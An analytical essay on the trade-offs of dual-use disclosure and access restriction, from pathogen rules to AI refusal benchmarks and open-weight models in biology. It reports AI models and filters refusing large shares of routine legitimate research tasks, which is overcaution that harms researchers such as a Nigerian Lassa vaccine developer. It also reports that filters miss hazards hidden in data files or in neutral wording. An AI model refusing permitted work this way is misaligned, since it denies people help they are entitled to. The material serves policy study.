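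| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Secrecy makes most sense in the military case and least in the open-source one. Information sharing is the hard case because defenders need the knowledge and attackers would also gain from it. Swire's abstract, which Farber (2004) forwarded to a mailing list in *Interesting article on security and disclosure*, gives the example of the FBI and the CIA sharing what they know. Managed access also belongs in the information-sharing case.

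Swire thinks computer security differs from older kinds because attackers can try again with little effort. A hidden trap works well against the first attack on a base but badly in mass-market software, which attackers can probe at home as often as they like. If each attempt has a 10% chance of revealing a weakness, 20 attempts have an 88% chance. Repeated applications can have the same effect. An attacker with a 40% chance of approval each time has a 78% chance of at least one success in three independent attempts. A gatekeeper who can't recognise returning applicants therefore has a much lower *r* than the figures for single applications suggest.

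Swire concludes that disclosure mostly helps attackers where an organisation can reliably identify its own defenders and order them to act. It helps defenders more than attackers where defenders are numerous, scattered and impossible to reach privately. So the balance depends partly on institutions. A trustworthy way to identify and reach defenders would move some knowledge out of the second, open-source case, because it could reach them without being disclosed to everyone.

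The model ranks effects as high or low without giving them numbers, so they can't be added up. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praises the model but calls it "semi-mathematical" for this reason.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on publishing research

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, divide the same two effects into smaller parts. They call the chance that an attacker would get the knowledge without its publication *counterfactual possession*, which plays the same role as *b*. An attacker must also be able to understand and use what is published, so the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. This is the same group that worries Lewis and colleagues. Releasing ready-made code extends the zone to people with little skill, while a deep scientific insight extends it to experts.

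For defenders, they ask how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. Software does well on all three, viruses without a vaccine do badly, and nuclear weapons do worst, because knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

Their treatment of master keys favours openness less than Schneier's does. Blaze wrote that no simple and completely effective remedy existed short of giving up master keys, and somebody would have to change the locks building by building. The news could help owners choosing a new system, but acting on it was expensive for those who already had one.

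Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. People can use AI to exploit ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, and nobody can patch those habits. Their 2020 judgement rests on examples, not measurement.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws that became public through full disclosure with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. Evidently many attackers did not already have the knowledge, even in the field where Hobbs's argument is most popular. But the result covers only attacks, and a full account should also credit disclosure with the repairs it prompted.

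Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else soon will. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The break-even condition supports this, because a restriction that is pointless for one gatekeeper acting alone can be worthwhile if all its rivals adopt it too. Suppose stopping an attacker is worth 2,000 wrongful refusals. With 80% bypass, a single gatekeeper breaks even only if stopping an attacker is worth 4,200, so the restriction fails. If all its rivals adopted the same restriction and bypass fell to 20%, the break-even figure would drop to about 1,040 and the restriction would pass. Honest people would also have fewer alternatives, so this works only if each refusal harms them less than about twice as much as before.

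### Defensive work and other omissions

Nobody knows *M*, so nobody can measure *r*. The National Research Council observes that a low refusal rate might mean screening is too lax, or that employers have already weeded out the unsuitable candidates. Screening can also change how other people behave. For example, an employer that starts testing applicants for honesty may stop using cameras, and thefts may go up. The condition also assumes that the gatekeeper wants to get the answer right. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes a later article by Swire in which a firm also bases its disclosures on what will help it against competitors.

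The most serious omission is the defensive work that people who were refused access would have done. *V* can include the value of a lost vaccine or security tool in a general way, but the condition treats *D* as fixed, even though such work is meant to reduce *D*. Shevlane and Dafoe do count help to defenders. They leave out the other benefits of science, such as economic growth, but say that these could justify publishing even when security suffers.

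The calculation can also include the restriction's effect on defence. With 80% bypass, the restriction stops 1.2 attackers and leaves 8.8 active. If the loss of defensive research makes each remaining attack more than about 14% worse, the restriction increases total harm, even if wrongful refusals do no other harm. With no bypass, only four attackers remain, and each attack would have to become more than 150% worse for total harm to increase. The critics' claim that restriction makes everyone less safe is therefore quite plausible when bypass is common but hard to believe when it is rare.

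Refusing most of the specialists in one disease could weaken defences by 14%, though refusing a random 5% of applicants might weaken them by much less. The threshold is also lower if some attackers never apply, because weaker defences make their attacks worse too. With 20 such attackers in addition to the original ten, the restriction would do net harm if it made attacks more than about 4% worse. Without the vaccine, a pathogen that spreads naturally would also keep killing people even if nobody ever attacked.

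## What restrictions cost legitimate researchers

The break-even calculation depends partly on how often a gatekeeper refuses honest people and how much they lose when they are refused or delayed. Evidence on these losses comes mostly from the American pathogen rules, which are more than two decades old. The select agent programme refuses hardly anyone, so the burden falls mainly on the people it approves, who face paperwork, delays and security expenses. AI models provide better evidence on refusals, because a tester can send the same requests to dozens of models and count the refusals.

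### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared published research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the rules don't cover. They counted papers per million dollars of US research funding. The results below come from CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010), a digest of news on infectious diseases. The costs per paper are the inverse of those figures.

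| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

Research on *Klebsiella*, the control, also became more expensive, so something besides the rules was pushing costs up. If costs had risen only as fast as they did for *Klebsiella*, an anthrax paper would have cost about $90,000 instead of $333,000, and an Ebola paper about $109,000 instead of $167,000. After adjusting for the control, costs rose by a factor of about 1.5 for Ebola and a little under 4 for anthrax, compared with the team's estimate of two to five.

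Morse notes that the number of papers a year still increased markedly after the rules took effect, even excluding reviews and other work that the rules don't cover. Funding had also risen sharply after the 2001 attacks, so it is hard to say how much more the field would have produced without the rules.

Morse, who helped to design the original rules, is cautious about blaming them for the lost efficiency. The study did not consider what kind of research people were doing. Laboratory animals and high-containment experiments on them had become more expensive, and universities were making scientists pay more of their own salaries out of grants. The control should already account for the salaries, since they affect *Klebsiella* research too, but the other points are more serious. Testing a vaccine on monkeys in a high-containment laboratory would cost far more than growing bacteria in a dish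 even if there were no security rules.

The Carnegie Mellon team also acknowledged that it could not match the money to particular papers. Because grants take years to produce papers, a sudden increase in funding by itself temporarily lowers the ratio of papers to funding.

The excess cost was much larger for anthrax than for Ebola, although the same rules applied to both. Perhaps Ebola laboratories already had tight security, so the rules added less, or perhaps anthrax research attracted more money after the letters than scientists could use efficiently. The figures fit either explanation. The rules very probably made research more expensive, but the fall from 17 papers to 3 overstates their effect.

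More organisations took part in research than before, and they worked together more, although Dias and her colleagues had expected research to become concentrated in a few institutions that could afford to comply. According to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), there was also no mass exodus of American scientists, and the US Army became much more collaborative.

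New scientists entered the field after the laws passed, but many did not stay. *Klebsiella* research did not have this turnover. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who had finished their degrees. That is plausible, since a field that suddenly attracts students will lose many of them a few years later.

The effect on international work was mixed. Papers written jointly by American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola and less common for anthrax. The decline in joint anthrax papers occurred in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, where the rules should have mattered least. American scientists stopped working with some foreign institutions and worked more closely with others. The paperwork may have favoured established partners, but the study can't show this.

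In telephone interviews, most researchers said that collaboration had increased since 2002, but that sending organisms abroad and getting visitors into laboratories had become much slower. Nearly all complained about paperwork, and Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that some thought it had doubled the time their work took. They had to record precise volumes even when moving a sample from one container to another in the same laboratory. Casman thought that "making the paperwork less absurd" would help a good deal, and it would presumably not help an attacker.

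In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of select agent researchers had spent research money on security upgrades, and over 20% thought the rules were affecting their collaborations. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents rated the personal background check as the most effective part of the system. But that survey left out researchers who had already quit the field, including the prominent scientists who announced that they would give up select agents rather than comply.

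Many respondents also feared that an accidental breach would damage their careers. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reports that Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, faced prison and heavy fines for keeping anthrax samples he should have destroyed, and ended up with a record that could prevent a military career. Counts of papers don't measure this kind of harm, although one such case can discourage people who are never at risk of prosecution.

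### How long approval takes

The FBI's background checks were slow at first. In November 2003, 3,855 applications were pending, 628 of them for more than 45 days, according to the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). Only 11% of applications had arrived by the deadline, thousands had missing or unusable information, and the FBI had halved the staff who processed them. By June 2004, the number pending had fallen to 401, and the FBI was routinely finishing checks within 45 days.

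Scientists often wait months before they can start work in laboratories that handle the most dangerous viruses. Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues (2012) describe the process in *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. Medical and psychological screening takes a month or two. A federal background investigation takes between three months and two years, depending on the clearance, although some institutions require only an FBI check. Newcomers then need training and many hours of supervised work in a pressurised suit before they can work alone.

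The virologist Lisa Hensley told Grant that getting into her Army laboratory took about a month in 1998, but that newcomers in 2010 needed six to nine months just to start training at a lower containment level. She had also spent nine months trying to obtain from Germany a virus that had killed an American soldier. However, much of the delay comes from the employer, because the Army adds its own requirements to the national ones. Some of the training would be necessary even without terrorism, because the work can kill the person doing it.

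Registering a whole laboratory can take even longer. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program received three new applications for registration, had 12 still pending from earlier years, and approved seven. The programme does not publish average waiting times alongside these figures. A year with an equipped laboratory and no permission to use it may cost a small institution more than all the paperwork that follows.

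### When the hazard is hidden in the data

AI companies refuse millions of requests, and recent tests give some idea of how many of those refusals are unjustified. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can open files, run programs and work through a task in several steps.

Experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional ones that conceal a hazard. In one routine task, an agent is asked for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. In one fictional task, the agent is asked to help produce a protein whose sequence is in an attached file, and it can find out that the protein is toxic only by examining the file.

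The team tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. It ran most of them with two sets of agent software, which made 16 configurations. These refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the concealed hazards.

This result is awkward for supporters of restriction. If the gatekeeper in the worked example refused attackers and honest people equally often, the restriction would break even only if stopping an attacker were worth about 10,000 wrongful refusals, instead of 830. Most of the configurations did even worse by this measure.

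Most refusals came from filters that the company runs separately from the model. OpenAI's filter stopped GPT-5.5 from attempting 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Filters often act before the agent has examined the data, so they depend heavily on wording. They can therefore block a vaccine researcher who names the virus but miss someone who avoids naming it to hide their purpose.

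Refusal rates on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.91 across the configurations. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the same surface wording triggers both. The correlation would also be high if some companies were stricter than others about everything, which weakens that inference. The correlation does show that the stricter configurations caught more hazards mainly by refusing more tasks of both kinds.

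The test was also deliberately hard on filters. The experts chose routine tasks full of words like "pathogen" and kept such words out of the concealed hazards, so any filter that relies on vocabulary was bound to do badly. The results therefore can't show how often a biologist meets a refusal in an ordinary week. (Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer and co-author of the test, calls his own daily experience "one of frustration" in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*.)

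One possible remedy is to let the agent consider the biology before a request is refused. When asked to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13%. But in one configuration GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine tasks on its own judgement, compared with 4% when asked to do them. The samples are small because filters blocked so much, but so far this approach has increased rejections of routine tasks more than detection of hazards.

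### When the question is direct

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, also from July, reached a much more reassuring result. They put 542 direct questions to 52 models and asked each one ten times. Experts had sorted the questions into three classes:

- 249 concern the most dangerous knowledge, which a model should withhold from everyone except people who test its safety.
- 149 concern dual-use research, which a model should withhold from the public but explain to verified scientists.
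- 144 concern harmless biology, including general questions close to a dangerous subject, which a model should always answer.

On BioTIER, a test built by SecureBio, most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The lowest scores were 76.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 78.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, and their wrongful refusals clustered near dangerous subjects. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes wrongful refusal as a minority problem.

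The models differed far more on the 398 questions that they should refuse to answer for the public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of them and DeepSeek-V3.1 only 5.6%. The highest rate for an open-weight model was 47.1%, by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before anyone had modified it. SecureBio estimates that the most capable open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in ability. Open-weight models therefore limit what the strictest company can prevent, though they also give honest people somewhere else to ask.

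The strictest models tended to refuse more harmless questions, but the trade-off isn't fixed. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for dangerous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the rate at which it answered harmless ones changed by no more than about two percentage points. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became noticeably more permissive. Such measurements go out of date quickly. Anthropic, whose models were the strictest in both tests, relaxed its biology safeguards in September, after both were published.

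### Why the two tests disagree

Part of the difference is how visible the danger was. In Marshall and colleagues' test, the dangerous request was in the question, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 95.5% of the time. When the hazard was in an attached file, no configuration refused more than 62%. Present safeguards are therefore much better at stopping people who ask openly than people who disguise what they want. This partly reassures supporters of restriction, who worry about large numbers of unsophisticated attackers, but a trained scientist could probably disguise a request better than those attackers could.

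The choice of models also matters. Many of the 52 models were old, small or open-weight and had few safeguards, and a model that refuses almost nothing will also answer harmless questions. All ten models in the other test were recent and ran behind a company's filter. A scientist who wants the most capable model will more often end up using one like these ten.

But the choice of models can't explain everything, because GPT-5.5 took both tests and got very different results. A third test, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), helps to show why. It asked 19 models to plan protein-design work, using three versions of the same request that differed mainly in whether the target protein was harmless, borderline or from something dangerous. The requests were direct, with no files and no hidden hazard.

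| Test | Harmless or routine requests | Share GPT-5.5 refused |
|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | Direct questions about biology | About 2% or less |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | Multi-step analyses of data files | About 44% |
| RefusalBench | Plans for work on ordinary human proteins | 57.9% |

GPT-5.5 readily explained biology but often refused to help people do it. BioTIER's harmless questions are, on average, shorter and more conceptual than its dangerous ones, so they resemble a student's questions more than a working scientist's. Wrongful refusal looks rare for the kind of questions a student asks but common for those a working scientist asks.

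Even a low refusal rate can cause many long tasks to fail, because a single refusal can end the whole job. If a model refuses 2% of steps at random and any refusal ends the project, about a third of 20-step projects will fail. In practice, refusals cluster by subject, so someone who studies heart muscle may never get one, while a virologist gets one in every project.

The tests also define wrongful refusal differently. BioTIER credits a model for refusing its 149 dual-use questions, even though a verified scientist should get an answer. If an unverified virologist asks one of them, the test counts a refusal as correct, but the virologist still goes without the answer. RefusalBench classes a request for proteins that bind to a bacterial toxin as dual-use, while BioSecBench-Refusal treats the same kind of request about snake venom as routine. Specialists evidently disagree about where legitimate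 help ends, so no single percentage can show how often refusals are wrongful.

On RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless requests and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%. The extra strictness had no measurable benefit on this test, since both models refused every dual-use request and all 15 requests in a separate set that explicitly sought harm. Grok 4.20 distinguished harmless from dual-use requests much better, refusing 3% of the harmless ones and 81.7% of the dual-use ones.

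Weidener and colleagues' results call for some caution. They found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of harmless requests, but in BioTIER it answered nearly all harmless requests and refused fewer than 30% of dangerous ones. The kind of question alone can hardly explain such a large gap, so how a tester connects to the model and scores its answers probably matters too.

### Who loses most

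The burden is heaviest on people who study dangerous diseases, and their research could reduce the harm from an attack or a natural outbreak. In BioSecBench-Refusal, the gap between refusals of routine tasks and refusals of concealed hazards widened as the biosafety level of the work rose from 1 to 3.

Some researchers affected by access restrictions live where the disease they study is spreading. After a resurgence of Lassa fever in Nigeria, the government asked researchers to develop a vaccine. One who responded wanted to compare the strains circulating there and choose parts of the virus for a vaccine to target. ChatGPT and Claude treated some of the researcher's questions as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek helped far more, and the researcher used it to design vaccine components that were ready for laboratory evaluation.

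This is one person's experience, and nobody yet knows whether the design works. DeepSeek's answers may also have contained mistakes that a better model would have avoided. But the case illustrates how a safeguard can burden an honest user without keeping the information from anyone, since an attacker could have asked DeepSeek too.

Lassa virus is a select agent in the United States, where it is mainly a possible weapon and an occasional import, but in Nigeria it is a disease that people catch. A filter based on American lists of dangerous pathogens will tend to refuse the scientists who have the most ordinary reasons to ask about them.

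Verified access could help legitimate researchers if they can get it. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI admits that its normal safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers" and offers a less restricted service to selected institutions with service agreements. Its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, was at first available only to qualified business customers in the United States, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Rosalind for Life Sciences Research*. OpenAI later invited developers anywhere to apply for defensive projects. But a small university laboratory may have no commercial agreement, no security officer and no record that OpenAI's reviewers would recognise, and an independent scientist has no institution to apply through.

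Small laboratories also have less time for applications than large organisations. The Carnegie Mellon study found no sign that the pathogen laws concentrated research in big institutions, but those laws came with a large increase in American funding, which could pay for the guards and cameras. A laboratory in Nigeria that needs access to an American AI model gets no such subsidy.

Public figures on these AI programmes' approval rates and waiting times are hard to find. Anthropic publishes target times for some decisions on computer security, and OpenAI tells applicants on its *Request access* page for GPT-Rosalind that it may be unable to admit them for now. Neither company gives an approval rate. The select agent programme reports each year how many people it approved and refused, and why. Until AI companies publish the same information, broken down by country and type of institution, outsiders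 cannot tell whether a laboratory like the one working on Lassa fever would be likely to get access.

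## Whether refused attackers can get the same thing elsewhere

In the break-even calculation, a restriction became five times harder to justify when 80% of refused attackers could find a substitute. Nobody has measured that share directly, but researchers have measured how much risky material is already public, how quickly open-weight AI models catch up with restricted ones, and what untrained people can do with such help. The evidence on public material and open models mostly supports critics of restriction, but the evidence on untrained people is much less clear.

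### Public tools and papers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of AI tools for biology, such as programs that design proteins. The study rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study of 375 biological tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

The first two percentages describe very few tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the study identified 1,107 tools but assessed only 57 in detail. The percentages therefore amount to about 13 tools with high misuse potential, eight of them fully open. Eight may be enough, since an attacker needs only one that works. But the rating partly reflected how easily people could obtain a tool, so we should expect many of the highly rated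 ones to be open. The study's more telling finding is that a tool's dangerous capabilities did not correlate with its accessibility. Developers of riskier tools were evidently no more careful about releasing them.

Published papers are another source. For *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026), Sharma, Singh and colleagues searched 52,713 biology papers posted on the preprint server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. A keyword filter picked out 2,361 that mentioned listed pathogens, sensitive techniques or policy terms. An AI model, GPT-4.1, then read the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent of these and scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work might widen the range of species a virus infects. It gave 232 papers an average score of at least 3 on one or more criteria.

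The 23% is a share of papers that had already matched a list of sensitive words. At that rate, all 2,361 matching papers would include about 550 flagged ones, or 1% of everything posted. Even that estimate depends on which model scores the papers. An open-weight model gave the same 1,000 papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, and Sharma and colleagues did not have experts check the scores on a large scale. They also stress that they measured whether information was available, not whether anyone could use it. The detailed methods are usually in the full text, which they did not examine.

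The paper also points out that an author can avoid a strict journal's review by posting the work on a preprint server, where the checks are quicker and lighter. Once a method is public, an AI company's refusal to repeat it protects very little, unless the attacker's main difficulty was finding or understanding it.

### How far open-weight models trail

If a company's AI model refuses a request, the user can download a different model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it only a few months behind leading American models on computer-security and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-security or dual-use-biology tasks. Other open-weight models do refuse some requests, but in the BioTIER test even the strictest refused fewer than half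 the questions it should have.

How much this helps an attacker depends on how good the free model is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. The research group Epoch AI gives similar estimates in *Open-weight models*, its running collection of results, as does the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, gives another in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

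| Source | Date | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

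A model can therefore seem to have nearly caught up overall but be further behind at the skill an attacker wants. AISI found that the gap in computer security was six to ten months through most of 2025 and then narrowed. Epoch AI used different tests, so its longer figure in October doesn't show that the gap widened again.

All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, although faulty hosting of the open models may explain some of the difference. Raschka also counts only models that the public can use, and companies may have reached the same scores in private earlier. Defenders with early access to an unreleased model could have a longer lead than the table suggests.

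An American law against releasing model weights would do little by itself to stop refused attackers from using open-weight models instead. The best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. Even without the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, which was about six months behind the closed models, attackers would still have Kimi.

### What a few months are worth

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interpreted the warning as implying that governments could no longer limit AI's offensive skills to well-meaning users, and agreed with that view.

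That is probably right about any particular skill in the long run, but "moot" goes too far. If companies always restrict their newest models, each new skill stays scarce for several months, which is the adaptation buffer that Toner wants defenders to use. The lag also suggests when to lift a restriction. Suppose a company refuses people at a constant rate for two years, but open-weight models match the restricted skill after six months. Three-quarters of the company's wrongful refusals will then come after attackers have a free substitute. Companies do sometimes relax a restriction as a skill spreads. For example, Anthropic allows all users of its September models to search source code for vulnerabilities (*System Card*, 2026).

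In computer security, six months is useful but evidently not enough. Project Glasswing's partners had a restricted model for about that long and, by Anthropic's account, had not yet reduced the risk enough. Even after developers find a flaw and write a repair, users still have to install it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Refusals by closed models could not have prevented that. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

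A few months is very little time in biology. Anthropic judged in September that its newest model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company sells this model to the public, with safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download on 4 November and matched Fable 5.1's general score by Raschka's measure.

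A general score doesn't test biology specifically, and open-weight models may be further behind there, as they seem to be in computer security. But if their biology skills follow the general trend at all, Anthropic's refusals can keep this kind of help scarce only for months, while a vaccine may take years. Running a very large model also requires expensive computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year, so someone working entirely at home might have to wait longer than the table suggests.

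### Leaving pathogen data out of training

A developer can't refuse people who have downloaded its model, but it can try to release a model that never learned the dangerous material. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from across the living world, but its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data.

Some evidence, including from the protein model ESM3, suggests that such omissions work. For language models, Sharma and colleagues summarise a 2025 study in which O'Brien and others removed dual-use text before training. The resulting models kept their general abilities and were much more resistant to later attempts to teach them the missing material than models with safeguards added at the end of training.

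The main objection to leaving data out of a model's training is that other people can put it back. Many viral genomes are public, and the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would cover only new data. Chan and colleagues report that another team trained Evo 2 further on human viruses and obtained a modest ability on a task that the developers had tried to prevent. They conclude that leaving out data is not enough by itself. O'Brien's filtered language models have a similar weakness, since they can still use dangerous text that a user supplies.

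This objection is strongest against claims that omission makes a model permanently safe. The team that retrained Evo 2 knew how to train biological models, and the result was modest. Omission therefore adds a step that would stop most amateurs and probably delay a specialist. The extra step is useful if an attack takes many steps, for the reasons given under the chain model, and omission is one of the few restrictions that still work after someone has downloaded the model.

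Leaving data out of training also affects honest users. Verifying who they are doesn't help, because a qualified virologist gets the same model as everyone else, with the same gaps in its knowledge. The developer could train a second version for approved users, but that would cost more, and the second version could be stolen.

### Why instructions are not enough

Even complete instructions may be useless to someone who lacks *tacit knowledge*, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of past weapons programmes, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the necessary expertise belongs to particular people and to teams that have worked together, that documents convey little of it, and that bad management can ruin a well-funded programme.

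Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose virologist worries Esvelt, is the usual example. It had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and in the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax. As far as anyone knows, these attacks killed nobody. The anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 was a strain used in animal vaccines. In 1995 the cult used nerve gas on the Tokyo underground instead, killing 13 people.

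We can't tell from one failed programme how often others would fail. This one used a vaccine strain, which better technique would not have made dangerous, so its failure is evidence about materials as much as about skill. The case supports restricting access to pathogens at least as well as it supports the view that laboratory work is difficult.

Scientists at SecureBio, the organisation behind BioTIER, think people rely too much on this difficulty. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term groups together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a documented procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. American universities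 awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, so the simpler skills are common. Jia and colleagues say the simplest routes to misuse need only these simpler skills.

That last claim matters most, but evidence about students can't settle it, because students have teachers who tell them what went wrong. An isolated attacker would have to work that out alone or with an AI model.

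### Trials with beginners

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested how much AI helps people who work alone. Its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, calls the study the largest and longest in-person randomised trial in its field. Most earlier hands-on studies involved ten people or fewer, or were short.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025 to attempt five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Nobody gave either group a written procedure or told them which materials to choose.

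*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* made a similar comparison on computers, with no laboratory work. The results look very different:

| Test | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Finished the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Score on virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Score on questions about human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |

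Chan and colleagues report that virologists scored 22.1% on the troubleshooting questions in their own areas of expertise. So AI could help a beginner outscore a specialist on a written test while making no clear difference to whether the beginner could finish the laboratory work.

The laboratory result is less reassuring than it looks. The 5.2% and 6.6% represent four people and five people, so the trial could have missed a considerable effect. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI got in the way, to 2.62. More of the people with AI also got through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. (Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource.)

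The trial partly supports both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, much as Jia and colleagues would expect. But hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, which suggests that combining several learnable skills is far harder than learning one.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, suggests that bad advice explains part of the failure. It looked at one of the core tasks, in which participants had to choose the right materials before starting work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 finished, so poor hands-on skill seemed to have stopped the other 44.

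However, many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the laboratory notebooks that only 29 people had followed a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded at the practical part, compared with 21% of all 56. The AI models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

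The 41% success rate probably overstates how well everyone else would have done, since the people who found a workable plan may also have been the most able at the bench. Even if 41% of the 60 people who requested materials had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished this task, one of three in the core sequence. Better advice might have doubled the number who succeeded at this task without making the whole sequence easy. Only a new trial with current models could show how much has changed.

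Other work suggests that machines could replace some of the manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. They also note that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that was confirmed in the laboratory.

### Restricting text, restricting coaching and checking DNA orders

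If the main obstacle for attackers is practical skill, the case for restricting published text is weaker. Refusing to explain how a virus enters a cell would then mostly inconvenience students, who can find the same explanation in a textbook.

The case for restricting expert-level coaching is stronger, because coaching supplies some of what a paper leaves out. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph does part of a supervisor's job. As Moulange argued, a trained scientist moving into an unfamiliar field might gain more from this than a beginner, since the scientist can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. The trials tested beginners, so they don't measure how much a trained scientist would gain.

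Working biologists want the same coaching, and some leading models already refuse them often. If coaching is the dangerous part, the companies behind these models are restricting roughly the right kind of help but refusing too many people who should get it. This is a reason to verify users before giving them practical help, while keeping general explanations open to everyone. Such a policy can achieve only so much, because open-weight models are getting better at coaching too.

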